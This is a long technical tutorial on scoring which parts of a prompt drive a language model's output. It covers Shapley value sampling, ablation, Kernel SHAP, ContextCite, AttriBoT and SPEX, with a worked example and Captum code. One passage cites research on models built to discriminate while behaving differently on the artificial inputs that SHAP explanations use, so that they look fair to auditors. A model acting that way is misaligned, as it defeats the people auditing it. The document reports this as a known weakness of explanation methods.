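"Paris" contributes 4.0 nats in three of the six orders and 0.2 in the other three. Each value is 1.9 away from the mean of 2.1, so σ is 1.9. With 25 orders, the default in Captum, the margin is 1.96 × 1.9/5, or about 0.75, so the estimate will usually lie between 1.35 and 2.85. A margin of 0.1 takes 1,387 orders. "French" contributes 1.0 in every order, so its σ is zero and one order gives its exact score.

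With only three features, sampling 1,387 orders is unnecessary because the six possible orders give the exact answer. The formula is useful for longer prompts. It doesn't include the number of features, n, so 1,387 orders would also be enough for a feature with the same σ in a 300-feature prompt, although each order would take more evaluations.

In practice σ is unknown, but if the range r between a feature's smallest and largest contributions is known, the variance σ² can be at most r²/4. It reaches this limit when half of the contributions lie at each extreme, as they do for "Paris". The range there is 3.8, so σ² = 3.8²/4 = 3.61 and σ = 1.9.

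Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the same bound for class probabilities. Adding a feature can change a probability by at most 1 in either direction, so the range is at most 2 and the variance at most 1. They calculate that about 65,000 samples per feature would then put 99% of the scores within 0.01 of their true values. The largest variance they measured for any feature, across 23 datasets and eight kinds of classifier, was only 0.44, which reduces the requirement to fewer than 30,000 samples. About a thousand samples per feature gave a reasonably small error, and with more than 10,000 all the scores were very close to the exact ones.

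This bound applies to prompts only if v is a probability. A log-probability has no lower limit, so its range isn't known in advance, and the usual solution is to estimate σ from the sampled contributions.

Maleki and colleagues object to the normal approximation because it is exact only for an infinite sample, and its error for a finite sample depends on an unknown distribution. They propose two inequalities that hold for any sample size. Chebyshev's inequality requires σ² / (δ × e²) orders, where δ is the accepted risk of exceeding the margin e. Hoeffding's inequality requires r² × ln(2/δ) / (2e²) orders. The table shows the results for "Paris" with a risk of 5%.

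| Method | What one has to know | Margin with 25 orders | Orders for a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | standard deviation | 0.75 | 1,387 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | range | 1.03 | 2,664 |
| Chebyshev's inequality | standard deviation | 1.70 | 7,220 |

The extra caution is unnecessary for "Paris". The number of orders in which it comes before "the Eiffel Tower" has the same distribution as the number of heads in 25 coin tosses. The estimate therefore lies within 0.75 of the true value 95.7% of the time, close to the intended 95%.

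The objection has more force when a feature matters in only a few orders. Suppose ten passages in a long prompt state the same fact, and the first one added back contributes 4.0 nats while the other nine contribute nothing. Each passage comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.4. In 25 random orders, a given passage has a 7% chance of never coming first. Its estimated score and standard deviation would then both be zero, making the score look exact. There is a 56% chance that this happens to at least one of the ten passages.

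Repeating the whole estimate with new random orders is a simple way to check, without a formula, whether the sample is large enough. Saavedra-Nieves did this 100 times for a problem with 190 players, in which local councils in Galicia had to share a reduced milk quota. The estimates for the council with the largest quota ranged from 52,425 to 52,499 tons, a difference of about 0.1%. If two runs on a prompt rank its features differently, the sample is too small to rank them reliably.

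Castro, two of his original co-authors and Elisenda Molina later addressed the variance of the original estimator in *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling* (2017). They used stratification, which divides the contributions into groups and samples each group separately, and reported gains of around 30% on average.

### When the scale reverses the ranking

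Shapley values, unlike ablation scores, can rank the features differently in nats and in probability. The table shows both versions of the Shapley values for the example, calculated from the same eight prompts.

| Feature | Shapley value, nats | Shapley value, probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 2.1 | 0.137 |
| "the Eiffel Tower" | 2.1 | 0.137 |
| "French" | 1.0 | 0.174 |
| Sum | 5.2 | 0.447 |

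"French" has the lowest score in nats but the highest in probability because the two scales weight the same steps differently. When "French" is absent, adding the first place raises the probability of "France" from 0.25% to 13.5%, which accounts for 4.0 of the 5.2 nats but only 13 of the 45 percentage points. Adding "French" multiplies the probability by 2.72 at any point in the order. This adds 0.4 percentage points at the start, 23 when one place is already present and 28 when both are.

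Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. The scores in nats show which features did most to turn a very unlikely answer into a plausible one, while the scores in probability show which did most to raise the share of draws that produce "France". Computing the probability scores takes no further model runs, because the probabilities can be calculated from the log-probabilities. Both rankings are worth checking if a conclusion depends on the order of the features.

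### Unnatural combinations

Shapley value sampling also evaluates prompts in which most features are missing, whereas ablation always keeps all features but one. Each random order starts with no features and adds them one at a time until all are present, so on average half of them are set to baseline. This makes the out-of-distribution objection more serious than for ablation.

Mixing pieces of two natural prompts can produce an unnatural one. Suppose "Rome" is the baseline for "Paris" and "the Colosseum" is the baseline for "the Eiffel Tower". The original prompt and the fully replaced one both make sense, but every order adds back one of the two original places before the other, so it includes a prompt with either the Eiffel Tower in Rome or the Colosseum in Paris. With "a city" and "a landmark" as baselines, all eight prompts read naturally.

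Kumar and colleagues also raise this objection. They cite an experiment by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate illegally on ordinary data but behave differently on the artificial inputs created by Kernel SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values by regression. The resulting explanations made the models look fair. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) goes further and argues that explanations differ from games in a basic way, because any group of players can form in a game, while an explanation should disregard some sets of features.

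Conditional sampling would avoid such mixtures, but it can give credit to features that the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi showed this with a linear model of diabetes progression that ignores seven of its ten input features. Shapley values based on conditional averages over the training data were non-zero for these seven features, but with a fixed baseline they were all zero.

When a prompt has a few hand-picked features, vague baselines and grouping solve most of the problem, and one can check this by reading the perturbed prompts. The objection remains strong for a long prompt divided into single tokens, because a typical evaluation would replace half of them with filler.

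### What the average conceals

A feature can score 2.1 by always adding 2.1 nats, or by adding 4.0 in half of the orders and 0.2 in the rest. Jumelet and Zuidema's objection to attribution scores therefore also applies to Shapley values. In the prompt about Anna's passport, where neither statement helps without the other, each gets 2.0 of the 4.0 nats. Two unrelated statements that always added 2.0 nats each would get the same scores.

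Kumar and colleagues give a more general example, a model that multiplies its inputs. If the inputs are independent and average zero, and the method averages the output over the possible values of missing inputs, that average is zero whenever any input is missing. All the inputs then get equal Shapley values, even if one is much larger than the others.

The individual sampled contributions contain information that the average leaves out. Those of "French" never vary, while those of "Paris" have a standard deviation of 1.9, which shows that "Paris" interacts with another feature. Sorting the contributions of "Paris" by which features were already present shows that the other feature is "the Eiffel Tower". They are all 0.2 when it is present and 4.0 when it is absent, whether or not "French" is present. This analysis takes no further evaluations if the software stores the individual contributions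 and not just their mean. With many features and few orders, however, the comparison may be too noisy to identify the interacting feature, and a small spread doesn't rule out a rare interaction. The shapiq library has separate samplers for interaction scores.

### Unique only after several choices

Users often justify Shapley values by noting that no other rule satisfies the four axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi reply that this claim of uniqueness is meaningless because researchers have applied the Shapley value to models in many ways, with very different results. For a given v, only one set of scores satisfies the axioms, but the axioms don't determine v. For a prompt, v depends on the target, the scale, the features and the baselines. In the example, changing only the scale reversed the ranking.

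The choice of features can change the score of even a feature that stays the same. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a model with a duplicated input, and it also happens in the example on the probability scale. If "Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower" become one feature, the score of "French" falls from 0.174 to 0.144, while the total for the two places rises from 0.273 to 0.303. "French" adds almost nothing when it comes before both places, which happens in a third of the orders when the places are separate and in half when they are combined. In nats, the grouping doesn't change these scores, because "French" doesn't interact with the places on that scale.

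Sundararajan and Najmi also show that the four axioms don't single out one method when inputs can vary continuously. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³ with inputs of 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, Shapley values divide the total of 216 into 170 and 46. Integrated Gradients, which also satisfies the four axioms, divides it into 180 and 36. The problem doesn't arise for a prompt whose features are either present or replaced, because Shapley's original theorem covers that case.

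Kumar and colleagues question linearity in particular. They cite a game theory textbook's description of this axiom as "not nearly so innocent as the other two", and argue that the sum of two games has no clear meaning. The sum does have a clear meaning for log-probabilities, because the games for the individual output tokens add up to the game for the whole text. The games don't add up this way for raw probabilities.

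### Whether an average answers the question

Even with a suitable v, a user may not want an average over all orders. Kumar and colleagues argue that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that some comparisons interest them more than others. One of their examples, taken from research on explanation, is a beetle that grows long wings if it has either of two mutations, but only at certain temperatures. When a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to explain the long wings by the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is.

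Kumar and colleagues see a conflict between this preference and dividing the credit among all three causes. The conflict is only partial, because the Shapley values still rank the temperature first. If v is 1 for long wings and 0 otherwise, they are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. Feature ablation matches the preference more closely, giving 1 to the temperature and 0 to each mutation.

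The difference matters more when someone wants to act on the scores. A developer who reads that "Paris" has a Shapley value of 2.1 might expect to lose 2.1 nats by deleting the name, but the actual loss is 0.2. As Kumar and colleagues note, the effect of changing one input is only one of many contributions to the average. The ablation score is the better guide for deciding whether to delete the name.

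Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP results but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Another study found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. Both results concern general uses of SHAP rather than prompt scoring, but an unexplained list of Shapley values for tokens would be just as easy to misread.

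Another criticism is that a feature can have a nonzero Shapley value even if it is irrelevant in the sense of belonging to no minimal sufficient set. A set of features is sufficient if it fixes the model's answer regardless of the other features, and minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. In the example, suppose again that "France" remains the most probable answer as long as its probability is at least 10%. Then "Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower" are each sufficient alone, and "French" belongs to neither minimal set, but its Shapley value is 1.0 nat.

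*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some functions, a feature that is irrelevant in this sense has a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one has a value of zero. It concludes that we should expect Shapley values to mislead decision makers. *Explainability is NOT a Game* calls every tool based on them fundamentally flawed.

These conclusions are too broad. A proof that such functions exist doesn't show how often the problem occurs in language models, and the result depends on what counts as relevant. "French" raises the probability of "France" from 16.5% to 44.9% when both places are present, so it would be strange to call it irrelevant when explaining that probability. If v were 1 when "France" is the most probable answer and 0 otherwise, "French" would have a Shapley value of zero and the conflict in this example would disappear. *Explaining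 Deep Neural Networks* (2020) is more convincing. It treats the two approaches as equally valid answers to different questions. Shapley values give a feature's average importance across variations of the input, while minimal sufficient sets give the features that a model uses on that input alone.

### Adding order and word order

Shapley value sampling never shuffles the words of a prompt, which would change its meaning. The random orders determine only when each feature returns to the prompt, and every feature returns to its original place. If "French" returns first, the model reads "Anna moved to a city, near a landmark, and took a French class".

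A related suggestion is to add the features only in reading order, since the model processes text from left to right. "Paris" would then score 4.0 and "the Eiffel Tower" 0.2, because "Paris" comes first in the sentence. If the landmark came first and all values of v stayed the same, the scores would be swapped. Reading order would make sense for measuring how much each piece adds to what a reader already knows at that point, but it makes less sense for explaining "France", because the model has the whole prompt available when it predicts that word.

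Leaving out some orders can be reasonable if there is independent evidence about which features depend on which. Kumar and colleagues describe asymmetric Shapley values, a variant by Frye and colleagues that can be restricted to orders in which causes come before their effects. A feature that merely follows from an earlier one then gets no credit. The scores no longer satisfy symmetry and depend on how much the user knows about the causes, which Kumar and colleagues consider a significant limitation. In the example, the city and the landmark are both evidence for the country, and neither mention causes the other, so there is no causal reason to put either first.

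## How many model runs are needed and how to save them

The number of model evaluations needed to score a prompt depends mainly on d, the number of features. Feature ablation needs one evaluation for the original prompt and one for each feature. Occlusion needs one for the original prompt and one for each window. Shapley value sampling, as usually implemented, needs d evaluations for each sampled order of the features, plus one for the prompt with no features, which all orders share. The table compares a five-feature prompt with a 500-token prompt in which each token is a feature.

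| Method | Evaluations | 5 features | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | d + 1 | 6 | 501 |
| Occlusion, window of 3, stride of 1 | windows + 1 | 4 | 499 |
| Shapley value sampling, 25 orders | 25d + 1 | 126 | 12,501 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ᵈ | 32 | about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |

For five features, sampling 25 orders takes 126 evaluations, about four times the 32 that the exact calculation takes, and gives only an estimate. Most of the 126 repeat earlier ones, because there are only 32 different prompts. The exact calculation takes fewer evaluations than sampling 25 orders for up to seven features, at which point the counts are 128 and 176.

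For 500 tokens, the exact Shapley calculation is impossible in practice, and sampling takes 25 times as many model runs as ablation, even when it goes through each token order in full. Doing so halves the number of runs, as Chen and colleagues point out, because the value after one step is also the value before the next. Calculating each contribution separately would take 25,000 runs.

### Model calls and running time

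One forward pass over the prompt and the target together gives the log-probabilities of all the target tokens, so each evaluation needs only one call to the model. A program that computes the probability of one target token at a time, appending each token to the prompt before the next call, needs 20 calls for a 20-token target. For 500 prompt tokens and 25 orders, the single-pass method takes 12,501 calls instead of 250,020. At a tenth of a second per call, the scoring would take about 21 minutes instead of seven hours.

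Some choices of v multiply the number of calls. If v averages over ten replacement names, most evaluations take ten calls. If the model returns only text, each evaluation requires generating at least one new response.

Batching, or sending several prompts through the model together, saves time because graphics processors work more efficiently on many texts at once. It doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. All three methods suit batching because the software can list every perturbed prompt before the first run. This includes Shapley value sampling, since its random orders don't depend on any results. Memory limits the size of a batch, and shorter prompts need padding to match the longest one.

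Caching avoids repeated computation when prompts share a beginning. For each token, a text-generating model computes vectors, called keys and values, that it uses to process later tokens. These vectors depend only on the token and the text before it, so two prompts with the same beginning have the same keys and values up to the first token that differs. From that token on, the software has to recompute them, even where the words are identical. If "a city" replaces "Paris", the cached vectors for "Anna moved to" remain valid, but those for the later words "the Eiffel Tower" don't.

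In feature ablation, the replaced feature is on average halfway through the prompt. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) calculate that caching therefore saves about half the arithmetic. In their tests, caching made ablation about 1.6 times as fast and changed the scores only by small rounding errors.

The prompts in Shapley value sampling share little of their beginning with the original prompt. If it has 500 tokens, an average of only about six come before the first replaced one. Within one order, however, consecutive prompts differ in a single token, so the cache from one prompt is valid for about half of the next. To reuse the cache, the software has to run each order's prompts one after another, but it can process different orders in parallel.

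### Stratified sampling

Another way to save time is to get more accuracy from each evaluation. Choosing the samples carefully can cancel part of the variation in a feature's contributions.

Stratified sampling, which samples groups of contributions separately, could use the positions in the order as its groups. "Paris" always contributes 4.0 nats in first place and 0.2 in last place. Its contribution varies only in the middle, where it is 4.0 after "French" and 0.2 after "the Eiffel Tower". The first and last places therefore need only one sample each, which leaves 23 of 25 samples for the middle. The margin of error then falls from 0.75 nats to about 0.26.

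Most features don't divide so neatly. Castro Cantalejo and colleagues reported gains of around 30% on average and more than 80% in the best case. They used optimum allocation, which takes more samples from groups with more variation. The variation is unknown at the start, so some evaluations are needed to estimate it. Sampling each feature separately also loses the saving from whole orders, because every contribution then takes two evaluations. The scores also no longer add up exactly.

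### Pairing each order with its reverse

A simpler method is to follow each random order with its reverse. In the example about Anna, one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values because the only interaction is between "Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower". Each adds 4.0 nats alone, and their interaction is −3.8 nats.

The interaction takes effect only when both places are present, so the place that comes later in the order receives all of it. Reversing the order gives it to the other place.

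| Order of adding | "Paris" | "the Eiffel Tower" | "French" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris", "the Eiffel Tower", "French" | 4.0 | 4.0 − 3.8 = 0.2 | 1.0 |
| "French", "the Eiffel Tower", "Paris" | 4.0 − 3.8 = 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Each place receives half of the interaction on average, which is its share in the Shapley value. The argument works for any number of features as long as no interaction involves more than two. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove this in *Shapley Values*, and the manual of the SHAP software had already stated it. One pair of orders takes 2d evaluations, or 1,000 for 500 tokens, if the software computes the empty and full prompts only once.

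An interaction of three features goes entirely to the one that comes last in the order. The feature in the middle of an order is also in the middle of the reverse, so it receives no share from the pair. The three features in the example interact on the probability scale, so the pair in the table gives "Paris" 0.107, "the Eiffel Tower" 0.196 and "French" 0.144, while the exact values are 0.137, 0.137 and 0.174.

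A second pair of orders is therefore a useful check. If its scores differ from the first pair's, at least one interaction involves three or more features, and the estimate needs more pairs.

### Which sampling method does best

Chen and colleagues compared sampling methods on ensembles of decision trees, for which they could calculate the exact Shapley values. With 10 and 79 features, the most accurate method was a paired version of the regression method Kernel SHAP. With 280 features, methods that sample each feature separately did better, probably because they used adaptive sampling, which takes more samples for features whose contributions vary a lot.

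To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues took the smallest dataset and added 100 features that had no effect. The extra features slowed all the methods, but they slowed the adaptive methods least. A long prompt may be similar, since many of its tokens hardly affect the target. However, decision trees are very different from language models, so the ranking of methods may not be the same for language models.

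*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) cites a newer benchmark by Witter and colleagues (2025). The four most accurate methods in that benchmark were sampling whole orders, Kernel SHAP, a version of Kernel SHAP that chooses its samples differently, and a method that first fits decision trees to the samples. Ordinary sampling of orders is therefore still competitive, and pairing is an easy way to improve it.

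### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP evaluates random sets of features and looks for scores whose sums best match the results. For a set S, it compares the sum of the scores of the features in S with v(S) − v(∅). It then chooses the scores that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors and add up to v(all) − v(∅). The weight of a set is:

weight of S = (d − 1) / [number of sets of size |S| × |S| × (d − |S|)]

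With ten features, a set of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a set of five. With these weights, a fit to all possible sets gives exactly the Shapley values. In the example about Anna, the six sets between the empty and full prompts have equal weights. The best-fitting scores are 2.1, 2.1 and 1.0, which are the exact Shapley values even though the fit is poor. It predicts that adding only "Paris" raises v by 2.1 nats, when the actual rise is 4.0, and it is also wrong by 1.9 nats for three other sets.

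Kernel SHAP assumes that the sampled sets are representative, but not that the model is linear. It needs more sets when the model has strong interactions. It also needs at least d + 1 evaluations, as many as ablation, because with fewer the best-fitting scores aren't unique.

The paired version evaluates each set together with its complement, the set of all the other features. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this gives the same scores as a fit that also includes a term for every pair of features. Their method, PolySHAP, can also add terms for larger groups, and in their experiments the additional terms made the estimates more accurate. However, PolySHAP needs more evaluations than terms, which limits how many terms it can include. For 500 tokens, single features and pairs alone make 125,250 terms.

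### ContextCite and sparse linear models

A method can use fewer evaluations than features only if it makes assumptions about most of the scores. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, assume that only a few sentences of the prompt matter and that their effects add up. The method works as follows:

1. It removes a random selection of sentences, keeping each one with a probability of one half.
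2. It computes the probability p of the original response and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
3. After repeating this for a set number of selections, it fits a linear function with LASSO, a form of regression that sets small weights to zero.
4. The weight of each sentence is its score.

In one example, 32 evaluations were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while ablation would need 99. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models and three datasets. With 32 evaluations, it matched or outperformed feature ablation and methods based on attention, gradients or text similarity. They measured the effect of removing the one, three or five sentences each method ranked highest, and how well each method predicted the effect of random removals. No method can beat ablation at finding the single sentence whose removal has the largest effect, because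 ablation measures that effect directly.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to single tokens.

The scores don't have to add up to the full change in v, and the procedure has difficulty with repeated facts. In the earlier prompt, where ten passages state the same fact, the response becomes less likely only if all ten are missing, which happens in one of 1,024 random selections. With 32 evaluations, there is a 97% chance that none removes all ten, and then every passage scores about zero. Their Shapley values are 0.4 each, which Shapley value sampling can pick up because it also evaluates prompts in which nearly everything is missing.

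### Large pieces first

Another way to handle a long prompt is to score large pieces and then divide only the important ones. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version called MExGen, which scores sentences first, then phrases or words within a few of them. If a prompt of 500 tokens has 25 sentences of 20 tokens, ablating each sentence takes 26 evaluations, including one of the full prompt. Ablating each token in the top three sentences takes another 60, for a total of 86 instead of the 501 needed to ablate every token in the prompt.

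At each level, MExGen can use ablation, L-SHAP or C-LIME. For all three, the number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of pieces. L-SHAP averages a piece's contributions as Shapley values do, but varies only the pieces near it. C-LIME fits a linear function to prompts that each have only a few pieces replaced, using, for example, ten times as many prompts as pieces.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring tokens, up to 20% of the text, and measured how much the output changed. The table shows the area under the resulting curve. A higher number means the method found more influential tokens. PartitionSHAP is the default method for text in the SHAP library.

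| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Ablation | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| News summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| News summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME came first or tied for first in four of the five rows. Its advantage over ablation was small for the two models with under a billion parameters and larger for Flan-UL2, which has 20 billion. All three models are older, so current ones might not give the same ranking.

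The main risk of this approach is that an important sentence scores low in the first round and is never examined more closely. If "Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower" were in different sentences, ablation would give each sentence only 0.2 nats, and both might drop out. A sentence can also score low because it contains one phrase that supports the target and another that counts against it. L-SHAP also can't detect redundancy between pieces that are far apart.

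### Cheaper approximations of ablation

AttriBoT, the method of Liu and colleagues, approximates ablation scores by combining caching with three shortcuts:

- It removes whole paragraphs first and scores sentences only in the paragraphs with the largest effect.
- It calculates the scores with a smaller model from the same family, using the large model's response as the target.
- It uses the smaller model to discard unimportant sentences, then scores the rest with the large model.

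Suppose a document has ten paragraphs of ten sentences each. Ablating each sentence in turn takes 101 evaluations, including one of the full document. Ablating each paragraph instead takes 11. Keeping only the two highest-scoring paragraphs and ablating their 20 sentences takes another 21, because the shortened document needs its own starting value. The total is 32 evaluations, and the last 21 are on a much shorter text.

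Liu and colleagues tested the shortcuts on a 70-billion-parameter model. On questions that require facts from several articles, the effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with those of the large model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. The best combinations of shortcuts were more than 300 times as fast as ordinary ablation and about 30 times as fast as generating the response.

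The AttriBoT paper also reports that AttriBoT matched ContextCite's accuracy with far less computation. The comparison favours AttriBoT because it measures accuracy by agreement with ablation scores, which ContextCite doesn't try to reproduce.

Scores from a smaller model show what that model relies on, which could differ from what the large model relies on when only the large one has memorized the relevant facts. Like ablation, AttriBoT can also give low scores to important information that appears more than once in the prompt. Shortening the prompt can change the scores too. If AttriBoT discarded the sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the score of "Paris" would rise from 0.2 to 4.0 nats, because nothing else in the prompt would identify the place.

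### Searching for a few interactions

Linear fits also reach a limit on prompts where features interact. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *ProxySPEX* that LASSO stopped improving as the number of evaluations grew, while methods that include interactions kept improving. Interactions are difficult to include because there are so many possible ones. A prompt with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million groups of five.

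*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids testing every group by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few features. One of its examples is the review "Her acting never fails to impress". Ordinary scores credit "never" and "fails" separately for the positive rating, while SPEX credits the pair.

SPEX represents v as a sum of terms, one for each group of features. A term changes sign whenever one of its features is masked or restored. The masks are based on an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal. Each important group then produces a recognisable pattern of signs across the results, and a decoder can use this pattern to identify the group's features.

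This method works for prompts with about 1,000 features, while earlier methods for interactions could handle about 20. It takes roughly 20,000 evaluations for 100 features. With the settings Kang and colleagues used, 1,000 features would take roughly 30,000, because the number of evaluations grows with the logarithm of the number of features.

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many evaluations because it also assumes that the smaller parts of an important interaction usually matter too. Butler and colleagues checked this on sentiment analysis and image captioning. On average, when an important group lost one feature, the remaining group was also important more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX evaluates random masks, trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the results, and extracts the most important terms from the trees. About 200 terms were enough in their tests, and Shapley values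 can be calculated from them without running the language model again.

In the experiments, ProxySPEX predicted the effect of random masks about 15–25% better than LASSO did. It used 2 to 8 times d × log₂ d evaluations, which is about 1,300–5,300 for 100 features and 9,000–36,000 for 500. Its advantage is smaller for estimating Shapley values alone. According to Fumagalli and colleagues, it beats Kernel SHAP with fewer than 5d evaluations, and the two perform about equally well with more.

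Both methods can fail if many small interactions matter. ProxySPEX can also miss an interaction whose parts have no effect on their own. Both methods use masks that remove about half of the prompt, so the objection about unnatural inputs applies to them as strongly as to Shapley value sampling.

Another approach is to choose each new prompt based on the results so far. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) treats the passages of a prompt like slot machines with unknown payouts. The method tries combinations that look promising or are still uncertain, and tests passages that seem unimportant less often. They report up to 30% fewer model calls than existing methods, with scores at least as good. The software has to wait for some results before choosing the next prompts, so part of this saving may be lost if large batches would otherwise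 be possible.

### Choosing a method for a fixed budget

The choice of method depends first on what the scores are for. Ablation is the right method for deciding whether to delete a single piece, however many evaluations are possible. ProxySPEX is more suitable for finding which pieces work together in a long prompt, if several times d × log₂ d evaluations are possible. For dividing up the whole change in v, the choice depends on how the number of possible evaluations compares with the number of features.

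| Evaluations available | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| 2ᵈ or more | Exact Shapley values |
| 2d or more, but fewer than 2ᵈ | Pairs of orders, at least two if possible |
| Between d + 1 and 2d | Ablation, plus joint replacement of features that may be redundant |
| d or fewer | Larger pieces, or a sparse linear fit such as ContextCite |

Reducing d is often better than switching to a method that needs fewer evaluations. Suppose 1,000 evaluations are available for a prompt of 500 tokens in 40 sentences. One pair of orders over the tokens would use all of them and leave no way to check the result. Twelve pairs over the sentences take 938 evaluations, and the differences between the 12 estimates show how reliable the scores are. Of the remaining 62, about 38 would be enough to test each token in the top three sentences once. Another 21 would be enough to replace the top six sentences one at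 a time and in every pair, which would show whether any two of them carry the same information.

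## Running the methods in Captum and Inseq

Captum, an open-source library for explaining PyTorch models, contains all three methods, and its class `LLMAttribution` applies them to models that generate text. Inseq offers only one of the three, occlusion, and applies it by replacing the vectors inside the network instead of the words of the prompt.

### One call to LLMAttribution

The code below scores the prompt about Anna with feature ablation. It uses GPT-2, a small open-weight model.

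```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer
from captum.attr import FeatureAblation, LLMAttribution, TextTemplateInput

tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("gpt2").eval()

inp = TextTemplateInput(
    "Anna moved to {}, near {}, and took a {} class. "
    "The country she lives in is",
    values=["Paris", "the Eiffel Tower", "French"],
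    baselines=["a city", "a landmark", "cooking"],
)
llm_attr = LLMAttribution(FeatureAblation(model), tokenizer)
result = llm_attr.attribute(inp, target=" France")
print(result.seq_attr_dict)
```

With the example's invented values, the last line would print 0.2 for "Paris", 0.2 for "the Eiffel Tower" and 1.0 for "French". GPT-2's actual values will differ.

`FeatureAblation` works on lists of numbers, not on text, so `LLMAttribution` translates between the two. According to the source code of Captum, one call goes through these steps:

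1. The wrapper converts the target into tokens. If the user gives no target, the model generates one from the full prompt.
2. The wrapper represents the prompt as a vector with one entry per feature, here [1, 1, 1], where 1 means that the feature is present.
3. `FeatureAblation` sets one entry at a time to 0. To score "Paris", it produces [0, 1, 1].
4. The wrapper turns this vector back into text, "Anna moved to a city, near the Eiffel Tower, and took a French class", followed by the second sentence, and tokenizes it.
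5. The wrapper runs the model, reads the log-probability of the first target token, appends that token to the prompt and continues with the next one. It passes on the total and the value for each token.
6. `FeatureAblation` subtracts these values from those of the full prompt. For "Paris" that gives −0.8 − (−1.0) = 0.2.

The other methods differ only in which entries they set to 0 and how they combine the results.

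The result contains `seq_attr`, which holds one score per feature for the whole target, and `token_attr`, the attribution matrix, which has a row for each output token and a column for each feature. Captum can plot both. The dictionary in the last line of the code is convenient for a template, but it uses the text of each feature as the key. If every token is a feature and the prompt contains two commas, the dictionary keeps only the second comma's score, while `seq_attr` keeps both.

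A few of the perturbed prompts are worth reading before a long run. Calling `inp.to_model_input(torch.tensor([[0, 1, 1]]))` returns the text from step 4 without running the model.

### Templates, tokens and masks

`TextTemplateInput` suits prompts with a few chosen features. The template can be a string with gaps, as above, or a function that builds the prompt from the features. A function can also repair the text around a missing feature, for example by dropping "near" along with the landmark. If the user gives no baselines, Captum replaces a removed feature with an empty string. The prompt then becomes "Anna moved to , near the Eiffel Tower", with a stray space before the comma.

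The optional `mask` assigns features to groups that the method replaces together. With `mask=[0, 0, 1]`, the two places form one group, and ablation gives the group a score of 4.2 nats. Captum reports that score for each member, so the output is 4.2, 4.2 and 1.0. These sum to 9.4 instead of 5.2 because the group counts twice.

`TextTokenInput` makes every token a feature and needs only the text and the tokenizer. All tokens share one baseline, so it can't replace "Paris" with "a city" and "French" with "cooking". A baseline given as a string must also be a single entry in the vocabulary. The default is token 0, which is commonly the unknown token according to the documentation, but is an exclamation mark in GPT-2. Many tokenizers add a special marker at the start of a text, which `TextTokenInput` also treats as a feature. Listing the marker under `skip_tokens` keeps it in the text without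 scoring it.

The attribution classes have their own baseline setting, which can cause confusion because it also defaults to 0. Inside `LLMAttribution` this default is correct, since it produces the zeros that mark absent features. The replacement text belongs in the input object, and `baselines` should stay unset in the call to `attribute`. Setting it to 1 there would replace every 1 with another 1, so feature ablation would change nothing and score every feature zero. Applying `FeatureAblation` to a list of token numbers without the wrapper uses token number 0 as the replacement by default.

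### Getting the target right

Captum encodes a target string with the tokenizer's default settings, and some tokenizers then add a beginning-of-sequence token. The wrapper would score that token as part of the output, and the model may treat "France", which follows it, as the start of an unrelated text. Passing the token's ID in the `skip_tokens` argument of `attribute` removes it. The `skip_tokens` argument of `TextTokenInput` is separate and applies to the prompt.

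A leading space in the target also matters. GPT-2 has different tokens for "France" with and without a space before it. The prompt ends in "is", so the target in the code starts with a space. Without it, the scores would be for the improbable text "isFrance". The mistake isn't visible in the result's list of output tokens because Captum strips the spaces before displaying them. Some other tokenizers add the space themselves. Users can avoid the problem by passing the exact token IDs as a tensor instead of a string.

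If the user gives no target, the model generates up to 25 tokens, choosing the most probable token each time. For the prompt about Anna, the output could be "France" followed by most of another sentence. `seq_attr` would then explain the whole output, while the first row of `token_attr` would still explain "France". The limit can also cut off a longer answer.

Passing `gen_args` replaces all of these default settings, including any the user doesn't specify. Passing only `{"max_new_tokens": 1}` therefore removes the default that turns off sampling, so a model that samples by default may produce a random target. Adding `"do_sample": False` prevents this. Another difference is that `skip_tokens` has no effect on a generated target. If the model ends its answer with an end-of-text marker, the total includes that marker's score.

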